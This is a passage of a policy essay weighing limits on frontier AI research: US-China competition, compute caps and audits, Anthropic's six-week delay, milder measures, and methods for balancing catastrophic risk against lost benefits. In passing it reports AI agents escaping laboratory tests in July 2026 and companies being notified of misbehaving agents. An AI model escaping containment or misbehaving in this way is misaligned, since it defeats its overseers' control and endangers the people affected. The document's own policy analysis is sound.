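American AI companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the United States halted research for two years and Chinese laboratories kept up their present speed, the Chinese laboratories would take the lead within the first year. For the second year, companies not bound by the halt would make the world's most capable models. For this reason, Winter and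 Bullock (2026) doubt in their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality* that restrictions only in democracies would lower the long-term chance of catastrophe.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American research would slow China too, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. They write for the AI Futures Project, which wants AI development to slow down. Chinese laboratories make some of their progress through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, and they could also steal American models or methods. It is hard to tell from outside how much they depend on copying, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

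In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. An American company could therefore work well below its top speed and still keep up with its Chinese rivals.

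America can slow its research only so much on its own before it starts to lose its lead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. In their example of a company today, the share is 64%. If a Chinese rival with one unit of computing power also spent 64%, it would put 0.64 units into this research, while an American company with 3.5 units and a 15% cap would put in 0.53. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a 15% cap is slightly stricter than America could adopt alone without gradually losing its lead, and a complete halt is much stricter than that cap.

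Parrack's argument also depends on the American advantage lasting. China might pool its computers in one project, or get around the export controls on advanced chips. A thief who copied an American model could quickly wipe out the lead. Parrack treats theft as a reason to slow down, because AI companies are not on course to withstand a foreign government's spies and need time to improve their security.

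Other advocates of slowing down think America cannot do enough alone. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, make verification central to it because America and China don't trust each other.

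Some rules depend much less than others on what rival countries do. If California required sealed test environments, fewer agents would escape from laboratories in California, whatever China did. But a rule meant to delay superintelligence for twenty years would achieve little unless every country able to build it took part.

Models that anyone can download raise a similar problem. Some developers publish a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, which lets people run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. A limit on American research would therefore at most delay criminals from getting a dangerous ability. That delay would be useful if defenders spent it repairing vulnerable software.

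### Hidden work and unclear definitions

A company could follow a rule on the computers that inspectors watch and break it on others. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that this applies even to rules that don't mention computing power, such as a delay before staff may use a new model. He concludes that inspectors need to know what all of a company's computers are doing to enforce nearly any limit short of switching off the chips.

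Larsen and Dean describe a scheme in which a company would log every job its chips run, including who ran it and how long it took. The company would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. This disclosure rule would not restrict anything by itself, but a cap on research would be hard to enforce without it.

Sorting the jobs is difficult because "recursive self-improvement" covers a wide range of work. Amodei explains in his November essay that Anthropic has used AI for years to make its chips' calculations more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other extreme, an AI system might build its successor without any human involvement. A law that banned the whole range would forbid ordinary programming help, but a company could easily avoid a ban on only the extreme by keeping one engineer to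 approve each step.

Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An inspector can check a date more easily than measure how much of the work is automated. Officials would still have to decide what counts as improving a future model. Using the new model to design training data clearly counts and using it to fix the company's billing system clearly doesn't, but using it to make all the company's computers run faster is a harder case.

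Larsen and Dean's definition would cover any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit this leaves many borderline cases. Limits based on this definition would also restrict a good deal of safety research.

Lifland and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by requiring companies to reserve a share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, for safety research and to publish nearly all of the code and results. A company would have little reason to slip other work into this share if its competitors could read it. But companies in countries without limits could also read the published work.

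Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks nobody yet knows what slowing frontier AI would mean in practice or how to enforce it. But he expects governments to try anyway, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has developed a better one.

### The six-week delay

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. The AI Futures Project estimated that this delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

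The effect is so small largely because Anthropic is delaying only one training run. Its staff can continue their other research, so the next model will start late but benefit from what they learn in the meantime. The same forecasters expect broader limits to have much larger effects.

| Limit | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic's other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
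| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Applied throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait | Applied from January 2027 to every improved model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Applied from January 2027 | About a year to a self-reinforcing surge in AI progress |

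The estimate for Anthropic is therefore poor evidence against coordinated limits. It is better evidence against rules that restrict only large training runs, since companies can move the same people and chips to other work. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would close this gap but impose a much heavier burden.

The longer delays are also uncertain. They come from one group's forecasts, and Lifland says the estimates for the waiting periods have wide ranges. The forecasts also measure time, while the suitability test is about risk, and a year's delay does little to reduce risk if people don't use the year to make AI safer. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

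In the reposted passage, Amodei says that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security around their weights. A delay in which the weights become harder to steal reduces the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is his own account, which outsiders would find hard to check.

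A company that worked more slowly might finish just as soon if it avoided setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If the slower company did finish just as soon, its limits would burden it little, but they would not provide any extra time, so their benefit would have to come from fewer accidents.

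### What milder measures can do

A limit that reduces the risk must still pass the necessity test. It fails if a milder measure, or several together, would reduce the risk as much.

Disclosure is the least burdensome alternative. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced systems report their safety tests and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as roughly five companies each sending an email every few months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, notes that incident reporting is also a light burden, because a company has to write a report only after something has gone wrong.

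However, reports depend on companies noticing problems and admitting them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that people under-report even when the law requires reports, as with bad reactions to vaccines. OpenAI took about a week to discover the worst of the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not have reported that part sooner. Whistleblower laws help when employees notice a danger and managers keep quiet about it. California's new whistleblower protections for catastrophic risks cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that covers other staff as well.

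Evaluators who work inside a company can find problems that it has missed or hidden. Their presence is more intrusive than a report from the company, because they see trade secrets, but it does not slow research much. But evaluators who can only write reports cannot stop a dangerous training run themselves. Someone with the power to stop it has to read the report and act in time.

Test results can lead directly to a decision, but a model can't be tested before its training begins. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company can estimate a model's computing needs before training, while test results exist only afterwards. A regulator asked to approve a training run could examine the company's security and its previous model, but not the new one. The earliest useful test of the new model comes during training or before staff start using it.

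In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to relying on such approvals to slow AI down. A company might discover a better training method, and a thief could steal it and do harm with it even if the company never built a dangerous model. Westover also compares waiting for a failed test to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

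Liability lets companies act without permission. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such harm. A similar duty with a lower damage threshold would suit break-outs like the one in July, which had identifiable victims and a company able to pay. It would work much less well for a disaster that bankrupts the company.

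Resilience means making society harder to damage, for example by repairing software and preparing for pandemics. Winter and Bullock mention the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, who wants to speed up technologies that favour defence. Unlike limits on American companies, better protection makes hospitals safer from everyone's AI, including models from China and models that criminals have downloaded. Resilience also restricts no research, but it is unlikely to be enough against a system much more capable than the people defending themselves.

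Winter and Bullock propose avoiding heavy rules for now and spending lavishly on the government's ability to regulate later. The government would hire more experts, test models, help companies protect their secrets, and write rules that take effect only when a specified warning sign appears. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock argue that early laws on poorly understood technologies often become outdated, citing a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Like Bengio, they want governments to start building a competent agency early.

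Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the officials, and that most of their proposals only provide information and staff. They left out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could use these to punish its opponents. That fear is reasonable, but without such powers officials might recognise a danger and have no legal way to stop it. Unlike a strict limit imposed in advance, the plan also depends on a warning that comes early enough.

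An economic model suggests that safety may depend less on slowing capability research than on moving computing power from customers to safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among these three uses. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company goes at full speed, and moving the computing power early cuts this to 51%. In another version, it falls from 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

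If the model is right, a rule that gives customers slower or scarcer AI is nearly as effective as one that also slows research. The model is weaker evidence against a long pause, because Gan limits how long any capability can be delayed, which excludes long pauses. The result also depends on how much Gan assumes safety research can achieve. A 51% chance of catastrophe would still be a very good reason to look for stronger measures.

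### Sparing small developers

A rule can also be harsher than necessary because it covers too many people. Regulators usually deal with this by setting thresholds. For example, the Federal Reserve applies extra scrutiny to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, but not to small-town banks.

California and the EU use computing power as their threshold, which a company can estimate before training begins. But computing power is becoming a worse guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below California's threshold. They also point out that computing power is hard to count, since a regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data.

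They would instead cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. By their count, five to ten American companies build frontier AI. Universities and start-ups spend far less than that threshold, and a large company could not escape the rules by training a smaller model. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as careless vetting of staff or poor protection of a valuable algorithm.

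Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the way America regulates banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they watch the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI company is more like a bank. Their approach only determines whom the rules cover, so a government could combine it with anything from incident reports to a strict cap.

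Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious about thresholds based on a company's general size. DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company, built a very influential model. Winter and Bullock note that it apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for R1's base model, while the final version of SB 1047 applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. A threshold for annual research spending is harder to stay under than one for a single training run, but it could still miss a small company that discovered a cheap method.

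Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend using computing power only as a first filter, to find the companies that deserve a closer look. This works well for a disclosure law, where a badly chosen threshold means some unnecessary paperwork for a harmless company. A cap applies without that closer look, so a threshold set too low stops harmless research and one set too high lets dangerous research through.

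### Comparing burden and effect

The method that Mougan and colleagues use for safety evaluations offers a more systematic way to test necessity. They plot each evaluation method as a curve on a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each point on the curve is one version of the evaluation. A tester can run a version with more tasks or better tools, which usually makes it both more effective and more burdensome.

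The regulator can then apply the three steps of the proportionality test to the graph. First, the regulator removes unsuitable evaluations, which fall below a minimum level of effectiveness. Second, the regulator removes unnecessary evaluations, which another evaluation equals or beats in effectiveness at a lower burden. The remaining points form a line called the Pareto frontier, along which the regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden. In the third step, balancing, the regulator chooses a point on that line.

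In Mougan and colleagues' hacking example, part of each method's curve is on this frontier, with the cheap HonestCyberEval at one end and the expensive CyberGym at the other. Burden includes money, time and interference with the company's business. They would weigh it against the company's size and consider how far the company had caused its own difficulties, for example by leaving too little time for testing before a launch.

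Mougan and colleagues designed the method for evaluations, where effectiveness means how much information an evaluation provides about risk. To apply the method to limits on research, a regulator would instead have to measure how much the limits reduce risk. This table uses invented figures to show what would happen.

| Measure | Share of risk removed | Burden (out of 100) | Passes the necessity step? |
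|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 5% | 1 | Yes |
| Evaluators inside companies | 25% | 5 | Yes |
| Ban in one country | 20% | 70 | No |
| International waiting period | 40% | 20 | Yes |
| International ban | 80% | 100 | Yes |

The ban in one country fails because the evaluators remove more risk at a much lower burden. The international ban passes because no other measure removes as much risk, and it would still pass if its burden were ten times as great. The method can therefore rule out a badly designed ban but never the most effective measure on the list, so deciding whether an international ban is worth its burden requires balancing.

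Real measures would be much harder to plot. A tester can run two hacking evaluations on the same model and compare the results, but nobody can observe the next decade both with a ban and without one. Measures also affect each other. Evaluators, for example, are more useful if officials can act on what they find. A regulator would therefore have to plot packages of measures, and seven measures can form 127 different packages.

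Starting with the mildest measure, as Mougan and colleagues suggest for evaluations, is also riskier for research limits. A regulator that sees a worrying result from a cheap hacking test can order a better test before the model goes on sale, but it can't try a stricter research limit after a mild one has failed to prevent an irreversible disaster. The method still helps to show where people disagree, because opponents of a ban have to either name a package of milder measures that would remove as much risk or admit that they accept more risk in return for a lighter burden.

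### If no test can show that AI is safe

Supporters of prohibition answer all these alternatives by arguing that nobody can show that a superintelligent system would stay under control. If they are right, an honest regulator would never approve one, and a rule requiring approval would amount to a ban. Any milder rule would allow systems that nobody had shown to be safe, so it could not be as effective.

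People on both sides of the debate accept that nobody can yet prove very powerful AI safe. Westover, who wants AI to slow down, writes that nobody knows even in theory how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Winter and Bullock, who oppose a ban, say that requiring proof of safety first would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Amodei is more optimistic and thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

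If requiring approval would stop the same systems as a ban, the ban would fail the necessity test, because a company that is refused approval can at least reapply. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that an approval requirement would be weaker in practice.

Westover argues that auditors may approve dangerous models, because safety arguments for AI will be complicated and depend heavily on judgement, and companies will press hard for permission to continue. The companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. Boeing's 737 MAX shows that this can happen even in an industry with far better evidence. But the same pressures would affect a ban, as companies would lobby for exemptions and argue that their new systems fell just outside the definition.

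Lifland and colleagues still think the best system in the long run would be a numerical limit on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, if outside assessors could enforce it. A risk just below that limit every month would add up to about 11% a year, more than a thousand times the level British nuclear regulators call unacceptable for one person. The assessors would also need to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, which nobody can do reliably for a frontier model.

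The case for prohibition is therefore strongest for systems so capable that any test would be guesswork, and it depends on the main countries able to build them taking part. It is much weaker for today's models, because testers can already measure many of their dangerous abilities and better containment could prevent break-outs like the summer's. Milder measures stop being enough somewhere between these two kinds of system, but nobody knows where, and a company might pass that point before its tests showed it.

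## How should a chance of catastrophe be weighed against the benefits lost?

A strict limit can reduce the risk of catastrophe more than any milder measure and still do more harm than good. The last step of the proportionality test, balancing, compares the harm with the good. The comparison is hard for frontier AI because the chance of an enormous loss is uncertain and nobody has measured the steady loss of benefits well. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several methods for making it, which can give opposite answers from the same figures.

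### What a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts these deaths among the harms of not having superintelligence, which he thinks could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Nobody knows how many of these deaths more capable AI would prevent, or how soon. New drugs would still need years of trials, and tools such as AlphaFold would stay in use under a limit on new models. A year's delay could plausibly lead to very few additional deaths or many millions.

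*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to annual American growth until 2040. If a limit delayed that boost by a year, the American economy would be 0.6% to 3.6% smaller than otherwise in each later year while the boost lasted, or roughly $180 billion to $1.1 trillion a year at its present size. The forecast includes ordinary automation and wider use of existing models, so a limit on frontier research would cause only part of this loss.

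Gan measures the benefits lost by the services AI customers go without. Slower research delays better models, and it also delays the point when research finishes and frees its chips for customers to use. In Gan's main scenario, the regulator allows customers to lose the equivalent of about two months of service during a period of rapid progress that would otherwise last 18 months.

There is no comparable estimate for lost knowledge, and the nearest evidence comes from other fields. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed that courts might hold more companies liable for faulty implants. Patents are a crude measure of knowledge, but the fall shows that even the prospect of a stricter rule can discourage research.

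Nobody has estimated the effect on the concentration of power either. Bostrom fears that a pause with a national security exemption would give the military control of AI and make a coup easier, and that enforcing a pause could require a powerful enforcement system. But a company working without limits might also gain dangerous power, so it isn't clear whether a limit would reduce or worsen this problem. The calculations that follow cover lives and money, and mostly leave out knowledge and power.

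### Expected value

The simplest method multiplies each loss by its probability. Suppose a year's delay costs 6 million lives that AI would have saved, about a tenth of the year's deaths, and that an extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by

6,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

If the chance of extinction were 1%, the delay would have to reduce it to 0.925%. The required reduction changes in proportion to both inputs.

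| Lives lost per year of delay | Deaths in the catastrophe | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 8 billion | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 6 million | 8 billion | 0.075 percentage points |
| 60 million | 8 billion | 0.75 percentage points |
| 6 million | 800 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| 60 million | 800 million | 7.5 percentage points |

In the row with 6 million lives and 8 billion deaths, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should support the delay even if it removes only a hundredth of the risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Ball's improvised figure of 0.01% is below the break-even point, so anyone who accepts it should oppose the delay even if it removes all of the risk.

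The longer a limit delays the benefits of AI, the more it must lower the chance of extinction to break even. If delay loses 6 million lives a year, a twenty-year ban would lose 120 million lives and would need to lower the chance of extinction by 1.5 percentage points. Forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If it postpones the benefits by the same amount, about 40,000 lives are lost on these assumptions, and the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 200,000.

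Counting deaths gives the death of an 85-year-old the same weight as the death of a five-year-old. If the people AI would have saved would have lived another ten years on average, and the average person alive has forty years left, the break-even figure falls from 0.075 to about 0.019 percentage points. If AI could also reverse ageing, each person it saved would gain far more than ten years, and the figure would rise steeply.

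An expected-value calculation can show how much good someone must believe a limit will do to justify supporting it, but it can't settle whether the limit is worth having. Nobody can observe whether a law has lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points, and forecasters' estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of thousands.

### Willingness to pay

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more to decide which safety rules are worth their cost.

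In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same $10 million value of a life to the risk of extinction. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. People can value their safety at more than a year's output because they stand to lose several decades of life.

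How much to spend depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and half of that risk cannot be removed. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit Covid, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

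Jones chose these inputs for illustration, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. The result is sensitive to the size of the risk. In the main case, where the risk of extinction is 1%, the first dollar spent buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk is 0.1%, the first dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth, so the best amount to spend is zero.

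The same prices can be applied to a limit on research. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American, or about 12% of a year's output per person. A one-year delay that made the economy 0.6% smaller for ten years would cost about 6% of a year's output, so it would be worth it if it lowered the risk by 0.1 points. If the delay made the economy 3.6% smaller for ten years, it would cost about 36% and would not be worth the same reduction in risk. These costs don't include the deaths caused by slower medical progress.

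Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* also uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American's risk of dying in such a disaster within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

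Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they care only about people alive today. Their examples include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and safer laboratories. Only taxpayers pay for these measures, so they are much easier to argue for than stopping research.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's central conclusion hard to dispute but notes that Jones doesn't say who would pay. It is also unclear how much the spending would reduce the risk, since nobody has measured the effect of safety research. The $10 million figure comes from choices about small, separate risks, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and these may be a poor guide to how people value the survival of everyone they know.

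### Planning for the worst case

Some philosophers recommend ignoring probabilities when they are too uncertain to use. Under the maximin rule, a government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction. If the worst outcome of a ban is slower progress, the government should choose the ban, however unlikely extinction is.

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi showed how badly the maximin rule can work. In his example, a New Yorker is offered a dull, poorly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires taking a plane. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires choosing the dull job. Nobody lives by this rule, and a society that did would have no aircraft and very few medicines.

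Maximin may not favour a ban. Without advanced AI, an engineered pandemic that it would have prevented could still kill everyone. The worst outcome is then extinction with or without a ban, so the rule favours neither option.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a narrower rule, which he called the anti-catastrophe principle, for cases where an outcome would be catastrophic and people cannot assign it a probability. Under this rule, governments should take special care to prevent the outcome, but they should still consider the cost, choose the cheapest precaution that works, and check that it doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own.

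A requirement for sealed test environments meets these conditions easily. A worldwide ban is harder to defend, because it would be expensive and might create its own dangers, such as conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating. Sunstein's principle sets no limit on acceptable cost, so two people who accept it can still disagree about the ban.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, think AI is a case for precaution of this kind. They point out that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, but say the risk is unclear and therefore impossible to dismiss. From this and the precautionary principle, the three lawyers conclude that governments have a duty to regulate. But governments could meet that duty in many ways, many of them much milder than a ban.

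In a 2009 study of climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion while still using probabilities. He showed that the rarest disasters can matter more than all the others combined. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and that each disaster ten times as large is a fifth as likely. Expected deaths then double with each step up in size, so the largest disaster considered adds more expected deaths than all the smaller ones combined.

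| Deaths | Chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.008% | 80,000 |

The largest disaster is the least likely but contributes the most expected deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If each tenfold increase in size made a disaster a hundred times less likely, the tail would be thin and the smallest disaster would contribute the most.

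Weitzman went further and proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a fat tail is infinite, so people should give up almost everything to avoid it. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this depends on treating the worst outcomes as infinitely bad. People don't behave as if they believed that. For example, they spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids. The loss of human life is also finite, at least among people alive today, because there are only 8 billion of them.

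A typical forecast can be misleading. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, a government that trusts them equally should plan for a chance of about 10%. Jones notes that the mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was above 10%, higher than the median. But the highest forecasts have the most influence on a mean, so a government that uses it has to be sure the pessimists are well informed.

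### Waiting for evidence

A government that can't yet tell whether a technology is safe might gain by waiting, especially if it couldn't reverse its decision later. Acemoglu and Lensman modeled this problem using an economy in which each sector chooses when to switch to a powerful new technology.

The model starts with a 20% chance that the technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and leaves half of those sectors unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still coming, to about 13% after ten years and about 8% after twenty.

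In this model, the best policy is to let the safest sectors adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The better technology calls for more caution because it can also do more damage. Its benefits also keep growing, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

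Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast because they would pay for only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is about using a technology, so it gives more support to keeping AI out of power grids for some years than to capping the size of training runs. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely. Gan's survey of this research reports that faster adoption is generally better when people learn from adoption itself, as in later work by Gans.

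AI researchers can learn by studying existing models during a pause, but, as Ball argues, some evidence comes only from building more capable ones.

### People who would die during the delay

Waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies before the benefits arrive. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

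His first calculation is for a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

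which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33.3%.

These limits are so high because the alternative is never to launch. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research makes a launch less dangerous every year. The table lists some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
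|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If a 20% risk is cut by 10% a year, it falls to 18% in the first year. Waiting is pointless when the risk falls very slowly, unless it starts out extreme, and a long wait is unnecessary when it falls very fast.

Bostrom's waiting times depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. Under that assumption, an average of 40 years left to live implies that 2.5% of people die annually. The real figure is about 0.8%, because most people are young and will die decades from now. Using 0.8% in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost eleven years for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. For a 5% risk, the best choice is still not to wait.

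Few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and Bostrom accepts that this kind of caution justifies waiting somewhat longer. He also notes that people's interests differ, since someone who is old or seriously ill has little time to wait, while a healthy teenager can wait for the technology to become safer.

He suggests developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the real system. But the plan works only if the system stays contained while they study it, and much weaker models escaped from their tests in July 2026.

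Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to support another when it was needed. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might leap forward dangerously when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't support any policy by itself, partly because it leaves out future generations.

Other writers doubt that readers will respect these qualifications. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent. A reader who commented on the paper expected people to quote it in support of acceleration, although its calculation sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that one part of a complicated ethical question can be worth studying separately. That is reasonable,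 but the calculation omits much that matters even to people alive today. Many care about what happens after they die, and a count of their own years of life gives no weight to that.

### A lawyer's formula

Lawyers also weigh goods that have no common unit, such as free speech and privacy. The German legal philosopher Alexy (2003), in *Balancing and Subsumption*, expressed their reasoning as a formula. For a limit on AI research, it compares freedom of research with the protection of life:

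*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line of the formula represents freedom of research, and the bottom line represents the protection of life. *I*₁ is how severely the limit restricts research, and *I*₂ is how severely people would suffer without the limit. Both are scored as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). *A* is the general importance of each principle, and *R* is how reliable the evidence is. *R* is 1 for reliable evidence, ½ for plausible evidence and ¼ for a claim that is not evidently false. The limit is disproportionate if *W* is above 1 and justified if *W* is below 1. If *W* is exactly 1, the legislature may decide either way.

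Suppose a cap on training is certain to impose a moderate burden, and that both principles are equally important. The numerator is then 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. Extinction counts as a serious harm, but if a court finds the danger only "not evidently false", the denominator is 4 × 1 × ¼ = 1, so *W* is 2 and the cap fails. If the court finds the danger plausible, the denominator rises to 2, *W* falls to 1, and the result is a tie.

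The cap fails because the scale stops at "serious". The death of one patient from a badly tested drug would score 4, the same as the death of everyone. An uncertain catastrophe can therefore count for less than a certain but moderate burden, however many people the catastrophe would kill. The formula also gives the same ¼ to a one-in-a-hundred danger and a one-in-a-billion danger if the evidence for both is equally poor.

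Alexy allows a finer scale, which divides each of the three grades into three and runs from 1 to 256. A burden in the middle of this scale scores 16. Extinction scores 256, and multiplying by ¼ for weak evidence leaves 64. *W* is then 16 ÷ 64, or ¼, so the cap easily passes, although only the number of grades has changed.

A court could also reach a different answer by treating exposure to a 1% chance of death as a serious harm in itself, since the exposure is certain even though the deaths are not. The harm would then score 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, and the cap would pass on the original scale.

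Critics object that Alexy's grades of "light", "moderate" and "serious" only rank harms and don't measure the distance between them, so multiplying them makes no sense. *On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to Niels Petersen, one of these critics, discusses whether the grades are more like a ranking or a measurement. The difference may not matter much in ordinary disputes, because the harms on both sides are roughly similar in size, but it matters a great deal when one of the harms is extinction.

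### Pascal's mugging

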